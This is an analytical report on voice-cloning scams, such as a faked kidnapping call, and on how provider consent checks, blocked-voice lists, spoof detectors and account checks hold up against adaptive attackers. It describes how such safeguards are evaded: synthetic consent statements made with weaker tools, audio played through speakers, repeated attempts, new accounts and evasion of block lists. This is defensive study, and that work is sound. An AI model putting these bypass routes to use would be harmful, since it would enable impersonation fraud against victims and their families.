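# How well technical safeguards against voice cloning misuse hold up against adaptive attackers

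## How cloned voices are misused and where safeguards can act

Voice cloning produces new speech in a particular person's voice from a sample of it. People who have lost the ability to speak use it to talk in something like their own voice, and advertisers and video makers use it to save studio time. Fraudsters use it to pose as relatives, executives and officials. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026) describe two cases of misuse in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*. In 2019, a British energy company sent $243,000 to thieves after a call imitating the voice of its parent company's chief executive. During the 2024 primaries, voters received robocalls imitating President Biden's voice.

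Several technical safeguards can hinder misuse. A provider, a company that offers cloning through a website or a programming interface (API), can check that the speaker agreed, screen its customers and the text they type, and add a watermark, an inaudible signal that software can later detect. It can also attach signed metadata, a cryptographically signed record of where a file came from. Phone companies and banks can run software that tries to tell synthetic speech from genuine speech. Speakers can add protective noise, a faint distortion meant to spoil cloning, to the recordings they post. Each of these safeguards will stop some people, but it is harder to say whether it will stop someone who knows about it and changes method. That question matters more for fraud, because fraudsters make their money by getting past safeguards.

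### From a voice sample to a clone

Most cloning systems build on text-to-speech, in which a neural network trained on recordings of many people turns text into speech. Sun and colleagues describe the usual pipeline. A first component converts the text into a sequence of speech sounds. An acoustic model then predicts acoustic features for those sounds, often as a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. Finally, a vocoder turns these features into an audio waveform.

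To clone someone's voice, the system also needs a speaker encoder, a second network that reduces the sample to a list of numbers, the speaker embedding, representing what makes the voice recognisable. The acoustic model receives those numbers along with the text. A few seconds of audio can be enough because the system has already learned the general patterns of human speech from its training recordings, and it needs the sample only to place the new voice relative to others. In the *Fortune* article *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, Arshad (2026) reports that the security company McAfee got an "85% match" from three seconds of audio. McAfee sells protection against scams, and a match score does not measure whether a relative would believe the result. Sun and colleagues add that models tend to drift towards the average speaker and lose individual habits.

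Voice conversion, the other way to clone a voice, starts from speech. One component extracts the speaker's sounds and another tracks the pitch. A conversion model combines both with the target's embedding, and a vocoder produces the same sentence in the target's voice. Fast systems, including tools that anyone can now download, do this while the speaker is still talking, so a scammer can respond to what the victim says. Conversion also leaves a provider with less to inspect, since the user never types a script.

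### A family-emergency scam, stage by stage

Arshad reports that Deborah Del Mastro, of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number one morning in May 2026. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, and he played what sounded like the daughter panicking and apologising. The voice then cut off, and the man began giving orders. Del Mastro followed them for five hours, wiring $5,400 to Mexico from several locations. The caller finally sent her to a grocery store to collect her daughter. When she didn't find her there, Del Mastro called her daughter and learned that she had been at work the whole time. Police are still investigating, so the belief that the voice was cloned is based on what Del Mastro heard.

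Nobody has published where the callers found a voice sample or which system they used. Arshad notes that scammers can take samples from videos that people post on Instagram and TikTok. If the callers did this and used a text-to-speech clone, the scam would have passed through these stages.

| Stage | What happens | Safeguard that could act | Who has to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | The scammer copies speech from a public video | Protective noise | The speaker, before posting |
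| Clone | The scammer uploads the sample to a cloning service | Consent check, account check, list of blocked voices | The provider |
| Script | The scammer types the daughter's words | Text screening | The provider |
| Audio file | The service returns the finished speech | Watermark, signed metadata | The provider, with someone later on to read them |
| Call | The victim hears the clip | Spoof detector, watermark reader | A phone company, handset maker or app |
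| Payment | The victim wires the money | Bank checks, a call back to the relative, a family code word | The bank and the family |

Providers are central to this table, and they have drawn attention in Congress. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to four of them: ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED. In her letter to ElevenLabs, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published, she asked questions that cover nearly every provider row: whether the company flags phrases common in scams, how it verifies consent, how often users get past its list of "no-go voices", and whether the public can detect its watermark. She also described a New York man who went to prison for taking around $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. In that case too, the evidence for cloning is the victims' own account; one recalled "my son's voice full of terror".

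A provider's safeguards have the advantage of acting before the scammer has spoken to anyone, but they do nothing about a scammer who makes the clone with downloaded software. If the scammer in this case did that, the first safeguard after the sample stage would have been on Del Mastro's phone. It would have had only a short burst of crying to analyze, compressed by the phone line, inside a call from a man whose own voice may well have been real. Speaker verification, the software some banks use to score whether two recordings come from the same voice, is poorly suited to this job because a good clone is designed to match the real voice closely. An ordinary phone call to the daughter exposed the fraud, but it came five hours late.

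### What the loss figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Most of this money has little to do with calls like the one to Del Mastro. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million, or 71%. Scammers in that category use AI to write thousands of different chat messages and to fake celebrity endorsements, some with cloned voices and many without. Another $30 million went to business email compromise, in which a thief poses as an executive or other company official, by email or sometimes by cloned voice. The "distress" scam is the category closest to calls that clone a relative's voice. Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to it, about 0.6% of the AI total.

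That $5 million is surely too low a measure of the harm, because the AI label depends on victims noticing AI, and the FBI says that many do not. The label is also new, and the FBI's comparison tables for older victims have no AI entry for 2023 or 2024, so the 2025 total cannot show whether the problem is growing.

The other common figure is the $3.5 billion that people reported losing to imposter scams in 2025, according to a press release from the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency. The scams arrived by text, phone, email, social media and search results. Business impersonators took nearly $1 billion and government impersonators about $920 million. An earlier FTC consumer alert (2026) put the number of reports above one million and attributed part of a 40% rise in government impersonation to text messages about unpaid road tolls, which involve no voice. *AI is making financial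 scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) mentions an FTC warning in November about calls that use relatives' cloned voices, but the agency's totals do not count such calls separately.

Surveys suggest that official reports miss most fraud. Gallup (2026) surveyed more than 5,100 American adults and estimated that scams cost the country $68 billion in 2025, about four times the $16 billion that people reported to the FTC for all fraud. Arshad adds that 12% of the scams in the survey involved AI or a deepfake. No public source gives a usable estimate of the losses from cloned voices alone. Applying the 12% to the $68 billion would not produce one, because the 12% is a share of scams, not of money, and includes fake video and images as well as voices.

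### How well listeners recognise a clone

Technical safeguards would matter less if people could hear the difference between a real voice and a clone. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested whether they can in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers from two short recordings each, using an ElevenLabs service that cost as little as $5 a month, and recruited 604 listeners online.

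One group of 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some voices might be artificial. When both clips were real and came from one speaker, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was a clone, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the figure was only 11%, so listeners could usually tell similar voices apart. The other 300 heard single clips, half of them clones, and labeled each as real or AI-generated. They correctly labeled 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, where guessing would give 50%. They did better with longer clips and unscripted speech.

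*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a newer and much larger study, collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners matched a clone to a real recording of its source in only 59% of responses, but they matched two real recordings of the same person in only 69%, because people sound different from one interview to the next. A person who rejected every voice that sounded slightly off would therefore reject many genuine ones. Both studies find a modest gap between clones and real speech, ten percentage points in *VIPBench*, and differ mainly in how hard the real recordings were to match.

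In the second experiment of *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), 50 British listeners labelled clones as human 70% of the time and real recordings 72%. The figure was only 39% for voices that the same company's software had generated without copying a real speaker. The test conditions favoured the clones, since each was made from about four minutes of source audio and the researchers removed breaths and noise from every clip.

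Scam scripts do not seem to make listeners more suspicious. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played the openings of fake bank, tax, lottery and prize calls to 22 people, who labelled 37.5% of them correctly, worse than guessing. That study is tiny and used stock AI voices instead of clones, so it is weak evidence by itself. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that people performed significantly above chance in a preregistered test. Practice may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses but did not make their answers more accurate.

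Most of the listeners in these experiments did not know the speakers, and no experiment tested a mother listening to her own daughter. In about 78% of the *VIPBench* judgments, the listener failed to name the famous person speaking. Familiarity should help, since people match voices they know more accurately. But Del Mastro heard a few seconds of crying over a phone line while a stranger shouted at her, and Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher whom Arshad interviewed, finds that a familiar-sounding voice lowers people's defences. Parents may therefore not do much better than the listeners in these studies.

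### Counting a detector's errors

A spoof detector is a classifier that labels a recording as genuine or synthetic from the sound alone. It can mistake genuine speech for fake (a false positive) or fake speech for genuine (a false negative). Barrington's listeners made the same two kinds of mistake, with a false positive rate of 32.6% and a false negative rate of 39.2%.

A detector usually gives each clip a score, and its operator picks a threshold above which a clip counts as fake. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine speech. Researchers therefore often report the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes and flags genuine clips at the same rate. A lower EER is better, and an EER of 50% is no better than chance. At that threshold, a detector with an EER of 5% tested on 1,000 genuine and 1,000 fake clips would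 wrongly flag 50 genuine clips and miss 50 fakes.

An EER is useful for comparing detectors, but it can badly mislead anyone planning to use one, because cloned and genuine calls are not equally common in practice. If a phone company screens 100,000 calls, 100 of which contain a cloned voice, a detector with both error rates at 5% would catch 95 of the clones but also flag 4,995 genuine calls. Fewer than one in fifty alarms would be correct. To reduce false alarms to a manageable number, the company would have to raise the threshold considerably, and the detector would then miss many more than 5% of the clones.

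### Attackers who adapt

All these error rates come from tests on clips collected in advance. An adaptive attacker knows or guesses which safeguard is in use and changes methods to defeat it. How much the attacker can do depends on their access, which researchers commonly divide into three levels.

With **no-box** access, attackers can neither examine the safeguard nor see its verdicts. They may suspect that a phone company runs a detector, but they have to rely on changes that tend to mislead detectors in general. With **black-box** access, they can submit material and see the response, as anyone can with a public detection website or a sign-up page that accepts some voice samples and refuses others. With **white-box** access, they know the safeguard's full workings, including the internal numbers of its neural network, and can calculate which small change to a recording will alter the verdict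 most. Everyone has this access to a detector that its developers publish for free download.

An attacker's access can change over time. Opening an account, for example, moves an attacker from no-box to black-box access. Senator Hassan asked providers about public detection tools. A provider that offers one helps journalists and victims, but also lets attackers test their cloned audio against it.

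A test on fixed data cannot measure any of this. The people who made the fake clips were not trying to beat the detector under test, and most made them before it existed. The result is also an average over the whole collection, while an attacker needs only one clip that works and can discard the rest. If an attacker can see the verdicts of the detector that misses 5% of fakes, and each new clip has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of *n* clips passes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 64% after 20 clips and 90% after 45. In practice, clips from one system are not independent and may all fail together. But an attacker who learns from each rejection should need fewer attempts than one who tries at random.

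A test of how well a detector resists adaptive attackers has to include an attacker who tries to evade it. Researchers have to state what that attacker knows and how many attempts they get. They should count an attempt as a success only if the altered speech still sounds like the victim, since a recording that evades the detector but sounds like a stranger is useless for a family-emergency call. An error rate measured on a fixed collection of recordings is still useful because it describes how the detector performs against people who aren't trying to evade it, including some fraudsters.

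## Consent checks before a voice is cloned

A consent check is any step by which a provider tries to confirm that a person has agreed to have their voice copied. These checks are important because hardly anyone can keep recordings of their voice out of attackers' reach. Steve Grobman, McAfee's chief technology officer, concedes in Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) that people can't practically erase their voices from the internet. If Deborah Del Mastro's callers used a cloning service, its consent check was the first chance for anyone to notice that her daughter didn't know her voice was being copied.

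### From a ticked box to identity documents

The weakest check is a box that customers tick to declare that they have the speaker's permission. They also submit a voice sample and sometimes a name, but the provider verifies none of this. The declaration can't establish who is speaking in the sample or whether the customer has ever met them, though it may later help the provider close an account or defend itself in a dispute.

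Some providers refuse uploaded files and make the customer record the sample through the browser. This prevents the most convenient form of misuse, uploading a clip from social media. But an attacker can still play the clip through a loudspeaker into the microphone. Unless the provider also analyses the sound for signs of playback, it knows only that some speech reached the customer's microphone.

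For its "personal voice" product, Microsoft requires a recording of the speaker giving permission in a set statement. In the US English version, speakers give their own name, name the company that will use the recordings, and acknowledge that it will "create and use a synthetic version of my voice". The customer types in both names, which must match the recording, and Microsoft compares the voice in the statement with the voice in the sample. It requires the same kind of statement before it fine-tunes a professional voice. Hardly anybody has said such a sentence in public, so a scammer is unlikely to find it in a video. Naming the company also limits what the speaker has agreed to. However, the customer knows the text in advance and Microsoft accepts a prerecorded file, so an attacker has plenty of time to fake the recording.

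A random phrase keeps attackers from preparing a recording in advance. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, demonstrated a "voice consent gate" in *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025). For each session, a language model writes two new sentences. One gives consent and names the cloning model, and the other is about an everyday topic such as the weather, to cover a wider range of speech sounds. The speaker reads both aloud, and speech recognition software compares the words with the text. Hugging Face recommends recording directly from the microphone and not allowing uploads. The system then builds the clone from the same recording, so the voice that gave consent is the one copied.

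If a customer wants to clone from recordings other than the consent reading, such as an hour of clean studio speech, the provider also needs speaker verification to compare the reading with those recordings. Checking both the phrase and the voice rules out old recordings and most people who don't sound like the target, but it cannot establish that a human produced the reading. The phrase must also state the consent, as it does in Hugging Face's design, because reading a random sentence about the weather shows only that the speaker was available.

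Finally, a provider can ask for documents. ElevenLabs' developer documentation, reproduced in Tessl's *PVC Verification*, includes a way to request manual verification of a professional clone by sending supporting documents. If these include proof of identity, a reviewer can link the account to a legal name, which no audio test can do, and investigators then have someone to look for. But a passport contains no voice recording, so the reviewer still can't tell whether the voice in the sample belongs to the passport holder unless the provider has another recording that it knows is theirs. Documents are therefore much more useful alongside a live reading than in place of one.

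### The March 2025 test of six providers

In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, published the best-known examination of these checks, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* Its researchers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice on six services, using existing audio. The table combines accounts of the test by NBC Miami and by Thomas Claburn of *The Register*.

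| Provider | Consent check | What the researchers found | Sign-up and price of a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box | The declaration was enough | $5 |
| Speechify | Ticked box | The declaration was enough | Name and email; free |
| Lovo | Ticked box | The declaration was enough | Name and email; free |
| PlayHT | Ticked box | The declaration was enough | Name and email; free |
| Resemble AI | Recording made live | Audio played from a computer passed | $1 |
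| Descript | Spoken consent statement | Hard to falsify without another cloning tool | Name and email; free |

NBC counted five companies with safeguards that were easy to bypass, including Resemble AI, while Consumer Reports counted four that skipped basic steps. The smaller number seems fairer. According to IT Brew, the researchers got past Resemble AI's live recording check but said the resulting clone was not "compelling". Sound that has gone through a loudspeaker and a second microphone makes a worse sample, so the check may have had some value even when it failed. A better recording or a better model could remove that advantage.

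The small test shows that a customer with no special skill could get past five of the checks, but it doesn't measure how often any of them fails. A failure rate would matter more for Descript's check than for a ticked box, which can't stop a dishonest customer. For Descript, the open questions are how many people would bother to obtain a synthetic statement and how often it would pass.

Claburn reports that several of the companies defended their practices when Consumer Reports sent them questions in November 2024, though five of the six did not immediately answer his own questions. Resemble AI told NBC that it had "implemented robust safeguards" against impersonation. According to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*, ElevenLabs replied that it screened customers, used a voice CAPTCHA, blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures and was adding signed metadata. Speechify did not respond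 to the questions, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which the advocacy group addressed to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general.

ElevenLabs' reply is consistent with the test result. The company's developer documentation describes the CAPTCHA, in which customers submit a recording of themselves, as a step in verifying a professional clone. The researchers had paid $5 for a clone that required only a declaration. A provider can truthfully list a strong check among its safeguards even if most of the people Consumer Reports is worried about never have to pass it.

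### What these companies require now

Speechify has changed the most. Until September 2026, developers using its API could meet the consent requirement by sending a name and an email address. Speechify ended this option on 23 September for every customer and API version, with less than its usual twelve months' notice, because it considered cloning a voice without checking for agreement a safety liability. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* describes the new procedure. The speaker reads aloud a phrase that the company issues. Speechify checks the recording against the phrase and the voice in the sample, then keeps the recording as the record of consent. Consumer Reports had asked for something similar, a technical mechanism to confirm that the speaker agrees.

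The API change applies to developers. On Speechify Studio, the company's website for making voice-overs, testers for the Consumer Federation of America found a ticked box, a field for a name, and a prompt to read a script that accepted other words. Their complaint is from July 2026, two months before the API change, and it is unclear whether Studio has since made the same change.

Descript still requires a spoken statement, which the customer can record in the program or upload. It refuses to clone people who have died or can't record the statement, and it prohibits audio "from an AI or artificial source". The help page says that using such audio violates the terms of service, but doesn't mention any software that detects it. Descript now lets customers generate speech with several ElevenLabs models, so they may face quite different consent checks for similar technology depending on which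 company's website they use.

It is unclear whether ElevenLabs itself requires verification for the cheaper kind of clone. FreeAcademy's *Voice Cloning*, a lesson on a teaching website, states that as of 2026 the company requires it for every clone. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, found that ElevenLabs' safety policy makes the user responsible for obtaining consent and specifies no method of confirming it. Sync, a company that uses ElevenLabs for text-to-speech, told customers in January 2026 that ElevenLabs automatically flags some voices, such as those of famous people, and can demand verification before generating more speech. A check that applies only to flagged voices would do little to protect someone who isn't famous, such as Del Mastro's daughter. Verifying every clone would be better, but a lesson for beginners is weak evidence that ElevenLabs does so.

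The March 2025 results for Resemble AI, Lovo and PlayHT may not describe what those companies do today.

### Instant and professional clones

Providers commonly sell two grades of clone and attach different checks to them. ElevenLabs offers instant clones from $6 a month and professional ones from $22, according to the software company Fora Soft, which last checked the prices on 20 November 2026. The difference in checks is easiest to see in PatientDesk AI's Turkish text-to-speech system, which the company sells through an API and its developers describe in detail in *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026).

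An instant clone in Alania-2 uses 3 to 30 seconds of reference audio. The model receives this recording along with the text each time a customer requests speech, and its weights don't change. For a professional clone, the system trains a small add-on to the model using one to five minutes of the person's speech. Training takes about two minutes on one graphics processor. When clones were scored on their similarity to a held-out recording of the real speaker, with higher scores meaning a closer match, instant clones averaged about 0.65 and professional clones 0.77.

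PatientDesk requires every customer to declare that the speaker consents, and it stores this declaration with the voice. For a professional clone, the speaker must also read a random Turkish sentence in the browser. The system draws the sentence from about three million combinations, and it expires after 15 minutes. A speech recogniser must recognise the sentence, and the speaker embedding of the reading must match the uploaded recordings. Saygili and colleagues report that instant clones have no live verification, so the only safeguard is the customer's declaration. The team plans to add live verification for these clones. The company does not yet watermark its audio, and it has no specific policy on public figures beyond requiring consent.

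They treat the two differently because a professional clone reproduces a voice closely. This makes sense as a way to protect actors and narrators, whose livelihood depends on fine differences in quality, but less sense as protection against fraud. The cheap clones in Barrington's experiment already fooled listeners most of the time, and a caller who needs a few seconds of panicked speech on a phone line has little reason to pay for anything better. If a provider applies the stronger check only to professional clones, this caller never faces it.

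Andreev, Gusev and colleagues (2026) say in *HeyGen Voice* that HeyGen, which makes videos of talking avatars, requires verified consent from anyone whose voice a customer clones and lets that person have the voice removed at any time. They don't explain how the company verifies consent, though the rule's effectiveness depends on it.

### When the consent statement is itself a clone

An attacker can use a cloned voice to fake a consent statement. After cloning the victim's voice with a service that has no checks, they can type the statement, generate the audio there, and submit it to a stricter service.

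Michigan Public's *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (2024) reports that researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British-American nonprofit, tried to clone eight politicians' voices with six tools in 2024. Three of the tools, Descript, Invideo AI and Veed, would only accept a recording of a specific statement, so recordings of public speeches did not work. The researchers got past all three by generating the statements with tools that lacked this requirement. Ten months later, Consumer Reports warned that Descript's check could be bypassed this way. Callum Hood, CCDH's head of research, concluded that weak tools make the others more vulnerable too.

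An attacker who already has a clone often wouldn't bother using it to pass a stricter service's consent check, which limits the attack's importance. But the stricter service may produce more convincing speech, or handle a language or an emotion that the first one handles badly. A mediocre clone may be good enough to fool the software that checks the consent statement but not a close relative of the victim.

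Randomising the phrase blocks old recordings but does little against a synthesiser, which can read a new sentence within seconds. Hugging Face acknowledges that its gate is not foolproof for this reason, and suggests that later versions might compare speaker embeddings or check where the audio came from.

Comparing embeddings would stop a customer from submitting their own voice in place of the victim's. It is as poorly suited to detecting a clone of the victim's voice here as it is on a bank's phone line. Developers of cloning systems use the same kind of measurement to judge how closely their clones match the original voice.

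The reported results for Alania-2 are good, but every impostor in them was a person speaking in their own voice, so they don't show how well the system rejects cloned speech. Saygili and colleagues set the threshold for a match at a similarity of 0.45 after testing it on 13 consenting speakers. They estimate that this threshold rejects 0.5% of genuine readings and accepts 0.45% of pairs in which the two recordings come from different people. (The 0.5% can't be a simple count, since the test had only 84 genuine pairs.) In a live trial, a reading by the wrong person scored 0.20, and the system rejected it within three seconds.

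Alania-2's own clones score far higher than those impostors. Instant clones averaged 0.56 with five seconds of reference audio and 0.64 to 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. If the consent check uses the same similarity measure as these experiments, which seems likely, the average clone would pass comfortably. Only clones that spoke Turkish from an English recording fell short, at 0.41, and the team's larger model, trained on the same data, scored 0.64 on that task.

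PatientDesk has anticipated part of this. Its API won't synthesise any sentence that a speaker has been assigned but has not yet read, so a customer can't use an instant clone from PatientDesk to obtain a professional one. The measure is sensible and takes little effort, and other providers could copy it. However, it does not stop speech made with another system, and PatientDesk has no way of telling competitors which sentences are pending.

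The phrase and the voice match do little to stop a customer who already has a good clone. The remaining safeguard is to test whether a person is speaking. A provider can use a spoof detector or a liveness check, which looks for evidence that the speech comes from someone talking now and not from a recording or a synthesiser. The procedure that Saygili and colleagues describe for Alania-2 includes neither. Speechify's description covers the phrase and the voice match but does not make clear whether the company also checks for synthetic speech.

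### How repeated attempts add up

A simple calculation shows how much rides on the spoof test. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real product. Suppose that an attacker submits a cloned reading to a provider with three tests. The cloned reading gets the phrase right with a probability of 0.95, passes the voice match with a probability of 0.90, and gets past the spoof detector with a probability of 0.05. If the three results are independent, the chance of passing all of them is

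0.95 × 0.90 × 0.05 ≈ 0.043,

or about 4%. An operator might be content with that. But the attacker can try again, and as with a detector on its own, the chance of at least one success grows with every attempt. After 20 independent attempts it is about 58%.

The same calculation gives the other figures below, for a provider with no spoof test and for one whose detector lets through only 1% of clones.

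| Attempts | No spoof test | Detector passes 5% of clones | Detector passes 1% of clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | almost 100% | 12% | 3% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 58% | 16% |

Without a spoof test, the attacker will probably succeed at once. With one, the number of attempts allowed matters about as much as the quality of the detector. Allowing three attempts instead of 20 cuts the attacker's chance of success from 58% to 12%. Keeping 20 attempts but making the detector five times better cuts it to 16%. An engineer can limit attempts in an afternoon, while making a detector five times better is a hard research problem.

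Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure would probably be below 58% for an attacker who uses only one cloning system, but it could be higher for one who switches systems or learns from each rejection. Providers should therefore answer only yes or no and withhold similarity scores.

ElevenLabs makes customers who have used up their attempts at verifying a professional clone wait 24 hours before trying again, according to *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice Clone (PVC)?* Support staff will also clear the failed attempts on request if everything looks correct. A daily wait slows attackers but doesn't stop them. At three attempts a day, for example, an attacker would reach 20 within a week. If the limit applies to each account separately, an attacker could avoid the wait by opening another account, which took only a name and an email address at four of the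 six companies that Consumer Reports tested.

A limit on each voice would be much harder to get around than a limit on each account. The provider would compare every new sample with those from recent failed attempts and stop accepting a voice that keeps recurring, whoever submits it. However, the provider would have to keep a record of the voices, and a malicious person could lock someone out of cloning their own voice by failing the check on purpose with that person's voice. The provider could send such cases to a human reviewer instead of refusing them outright, but it still wouldn't detect attempts at other companies.

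### Honest people who fail the check

Strict limits on attempts can lock out genuine customers, because the causes of their failures tend to persist. If a genuine speaker passed 90% of the time and each attempt were independent, 99.9% of genuine speakers would succeed within three attempts. But a narrator who recorded the sample in a studio and does the check on a laptop may fail every time. ElevenLabs advises customers who fail to check that the browser can use the microphone, avoid background noise, read each line only once, speak in a style similar to that of their training audio, and make sure that the computer's microphone sounds like the uploaded recordings. Customers who still can't pass need a support desk, which is also the obvious place for a fraudster to ask for help.

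Language is also a problem. Descript accepts consent statements only in English, even from customers who want speech in another language, while Microsoft supplies its statement in many languages and requires the version that matches the sample. Error rates measured on a few volunteers also may not hold for everyone else. Thirteen speakers are too few to show how well Alania-2's voice match works for people such as those who stammer or whose voices have changed with age or illness.

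People who have lost the ability to speak have perhaps the most to gain from voice cloning, but a live consent check can exclude them. Someone whose natural voice is preserved only in old family videos can't read a new sentence in that voice. Descript says it cannot clone the voice of someone who is unable to record the consent statement.

A set statement has an advantage over a random phrase for people who know they are going to lose their voice. They could record it while they can still speak, and a provider that accepts uploads, as Microsoft does, could use the recording afterwards. They can't do this with a sentence that expires after 15 minutes, but a provider can't relax that limit for everyone without letting fraudsters use old recordings again.

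Manual review is the better option. A reviewer could check identity documents, a letter from a doctor or speech therapist, and the old recordings, and could talk to the applicant by video or through a relative. Each case would be slow and expensive to review, and somebody will eventually send forged papers. But such applicants are few compared with ordinary customers, so a provider can spend an hour on each. A scammer who wants to clone a new victim's voice every day can't easily produce a convincing medical history for each one.

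### Keeping a record of someone's voice

For every voice match, the provider must compute a voiceprint, a speaker embedding used to recognise a person. These embeddings may count as biometric data under European and Illinois law, and ConductAtlas flags both as legal risks for cloning companies. A provider has to decide whether to keep the embedding, the recording it came from, or neither.

Saygili and colleagues report that PatientDesk computes speaker embeddings in memory without storing them, deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training, and asks speakers for separate consent to the biometric comparison. Speechify instead keeps the spoken phrase as its record of consent. If a speaker later denies having agreed, Speechify can play the recording, while a company that has deleted its recordings has only a database entry to show. After a fraud, an investigator would also want to examine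 the recording to find out whether the spoken consent was synthetic.

Stored consent recordings could leak. They contain clear speech from people whose names may be in the files, which is very close to what a fraudster would want for cloning them, and customers cannot change their voice as they would a stolen password. Storing only the speaker embeddings would reduce the harm but not remove it, because some cloning systems take an embedding as input, and a thief with a compatible system might be able to use a stolen one directly.

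Protecting speakers from the provider can conflict with protecting them from its customers. A company that stores nothing about rejected voices can't tell when someone submits the same voice again under a new email address. It could keep embeddings from failed attempts for a few weeks, encrypted and stored separately from any names, and then delete them. That would cover the period when a determined attacker is likely to retry, without keeping voiceprints of the much larger number of people who pass the first time.

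## Account checks, blocked voices and text screening

A provider that limits the number of failed consent checks must recognise when the same person tries again, and it can usually identify people only by their accounts. It can tie accounts more closely to real people by asking for identity or payment details at sign-up. It can also refuse to clone certain voices, screen the text that customers want spoken, and keep logs that link a finished clip to the account that made it. These measures don't need the speaker to take part, so they can add some protection where the consent check is only a ticked box.

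### Identity and payment checks at sign-up

A provider learns almost nothing about a customer from an email address, since anyone can open a new one in minutes. A phone number or payment card is more useful because a phone company or bank usually knows who holds it, and the provider can refuse the same number or card after a ban. A stricter check compares an identity document with a live photograph of the customer. A banned customer then needs another person's document to come back, and the police have a legal name to start from.

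According to ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024), everyone who clones a voice must give contact and payment details, which help the company refuse accounts linked to fraud or to high-risk regions. The fee is no obstacle, since new customers could subscribe for $1 a month in 2024, according to 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed*, while Del Mastro's callers took $5,400 from her. The usefulness of the card details depends on whose card it is, and professional fraudsters can often get other people's. If they are banned, they only have to pay for another account.

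Speechify asked for less when the Consumer Federation of America (2026) tested it with UCLA law students for a complaint filed on 27 July. The testers needed only an email address to open an account and could enter any name. They also found gaps in the paywall: a voice cloned on Speechify Studio worked in the company's free text-to-speech product, and they could keep audio from the free product despite its restriction on downloads. The Consumer Federation of America argues that such accounts leave no trail to a real person. That is a fair description of an account opened with a false name and someone else's card, but it goes too far for customers who pay with their own card, since the complaint lists cloning as a feature of paid Studio plans, which start at $19 a month.

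These findings come from an advocacy group that wants regulators to act against the company. Speechify does not appear to have responded publicly to the complaint.

### Lists of blocked voices

A blocked-voice list uses speaker verification to prevent the cloning of protected voices. The provider stores a speaker embedding for each protected person, compares every uploaded sample with all of them, and blocks the clone if it finds a close match. A consent check instead lets the customer continue when the voices match closely. ElevenLabs introduced its "No-Go Voices" list after the Biden robocall. The company does not publish the hundreds of names on the list or explain how it matches voices.

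Long lists create a statistical problem. If a comparison with one unrelated voice gives a false match with probability *f*, and the comparisons are independent, then the chance that an honest customer matches at least one of *N* listed voices is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ.

The threshold that Saygili and colleagues chose for Alania-2's consent check gives *f* = 0.45%, which is fine for a single comparison. Against a list of 500 people, it would wrongly refuse about 90% of honest customers. Keeping wrongful refusals to 1% would require an *f* of about 0.002%. The real figures would be less extreme, because a young woman's voice will never match most of the old men on a list of politicians. Still, the provider has to demand a much closer match than in a consent check, which makes it easier for a poor or altered recording of a listed person to pass.

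The best public count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), whose researchers also got past three consent statements with synthetic speech. On each of six services, they tried to generate five false statements in the voice of each of eight politicians, for a total of 40 tests per service.

| Service | Convincing clone | Blocked | Unconvincing |
|---|---|---|---|
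| Speechify | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| PlayHT | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Invideo AI | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| Descript | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Veed | 27 | 0 | 13 |
| ElevenLabs | 14 | 25 | 1 |

All 25 blocks came from ElevenLabs. The company refused to clone the five American and British politicians in the test, whatever they were supposed to say, and cloned all three politicians from the European Union. Its list of blocked voices seems to have included the first five but not the other three, so the 40 tests amount to about eight decisions, one per voice. Aleksandra Pedraszewska, ElevenLabs' head of AI safety, welcomed the study and acknowledged that there was more work to do, according to Newsday.

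The researchers had taken their samples from ordinary public videos, so their result applies to customers who upload a politician's voice openly. In 2024, 404 Media deliberately evaded the list and got clones of both Biden and Taylor Swift from ElevenLabs. This single success by motivated journalists doesn't establish how often the list fails, and ElevenLabs may have closed the gap since. It does show that a perfect score on open uploads is little evidence of how well the list stops people who try to evade it.

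Two years later, the Consumer Federation of America's testers met no such block at Speechify. They used Speechify Studio to clone Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone read out the message from the 2024 robocall. Speechify makes customers tick a box to confirm that they are not submitting the voice of a celebrity or politician. The company has also advertised a "Barack Obama voice simulator" on its blog, and according to the complaint, there was no sign that Obama had licensed his voice.

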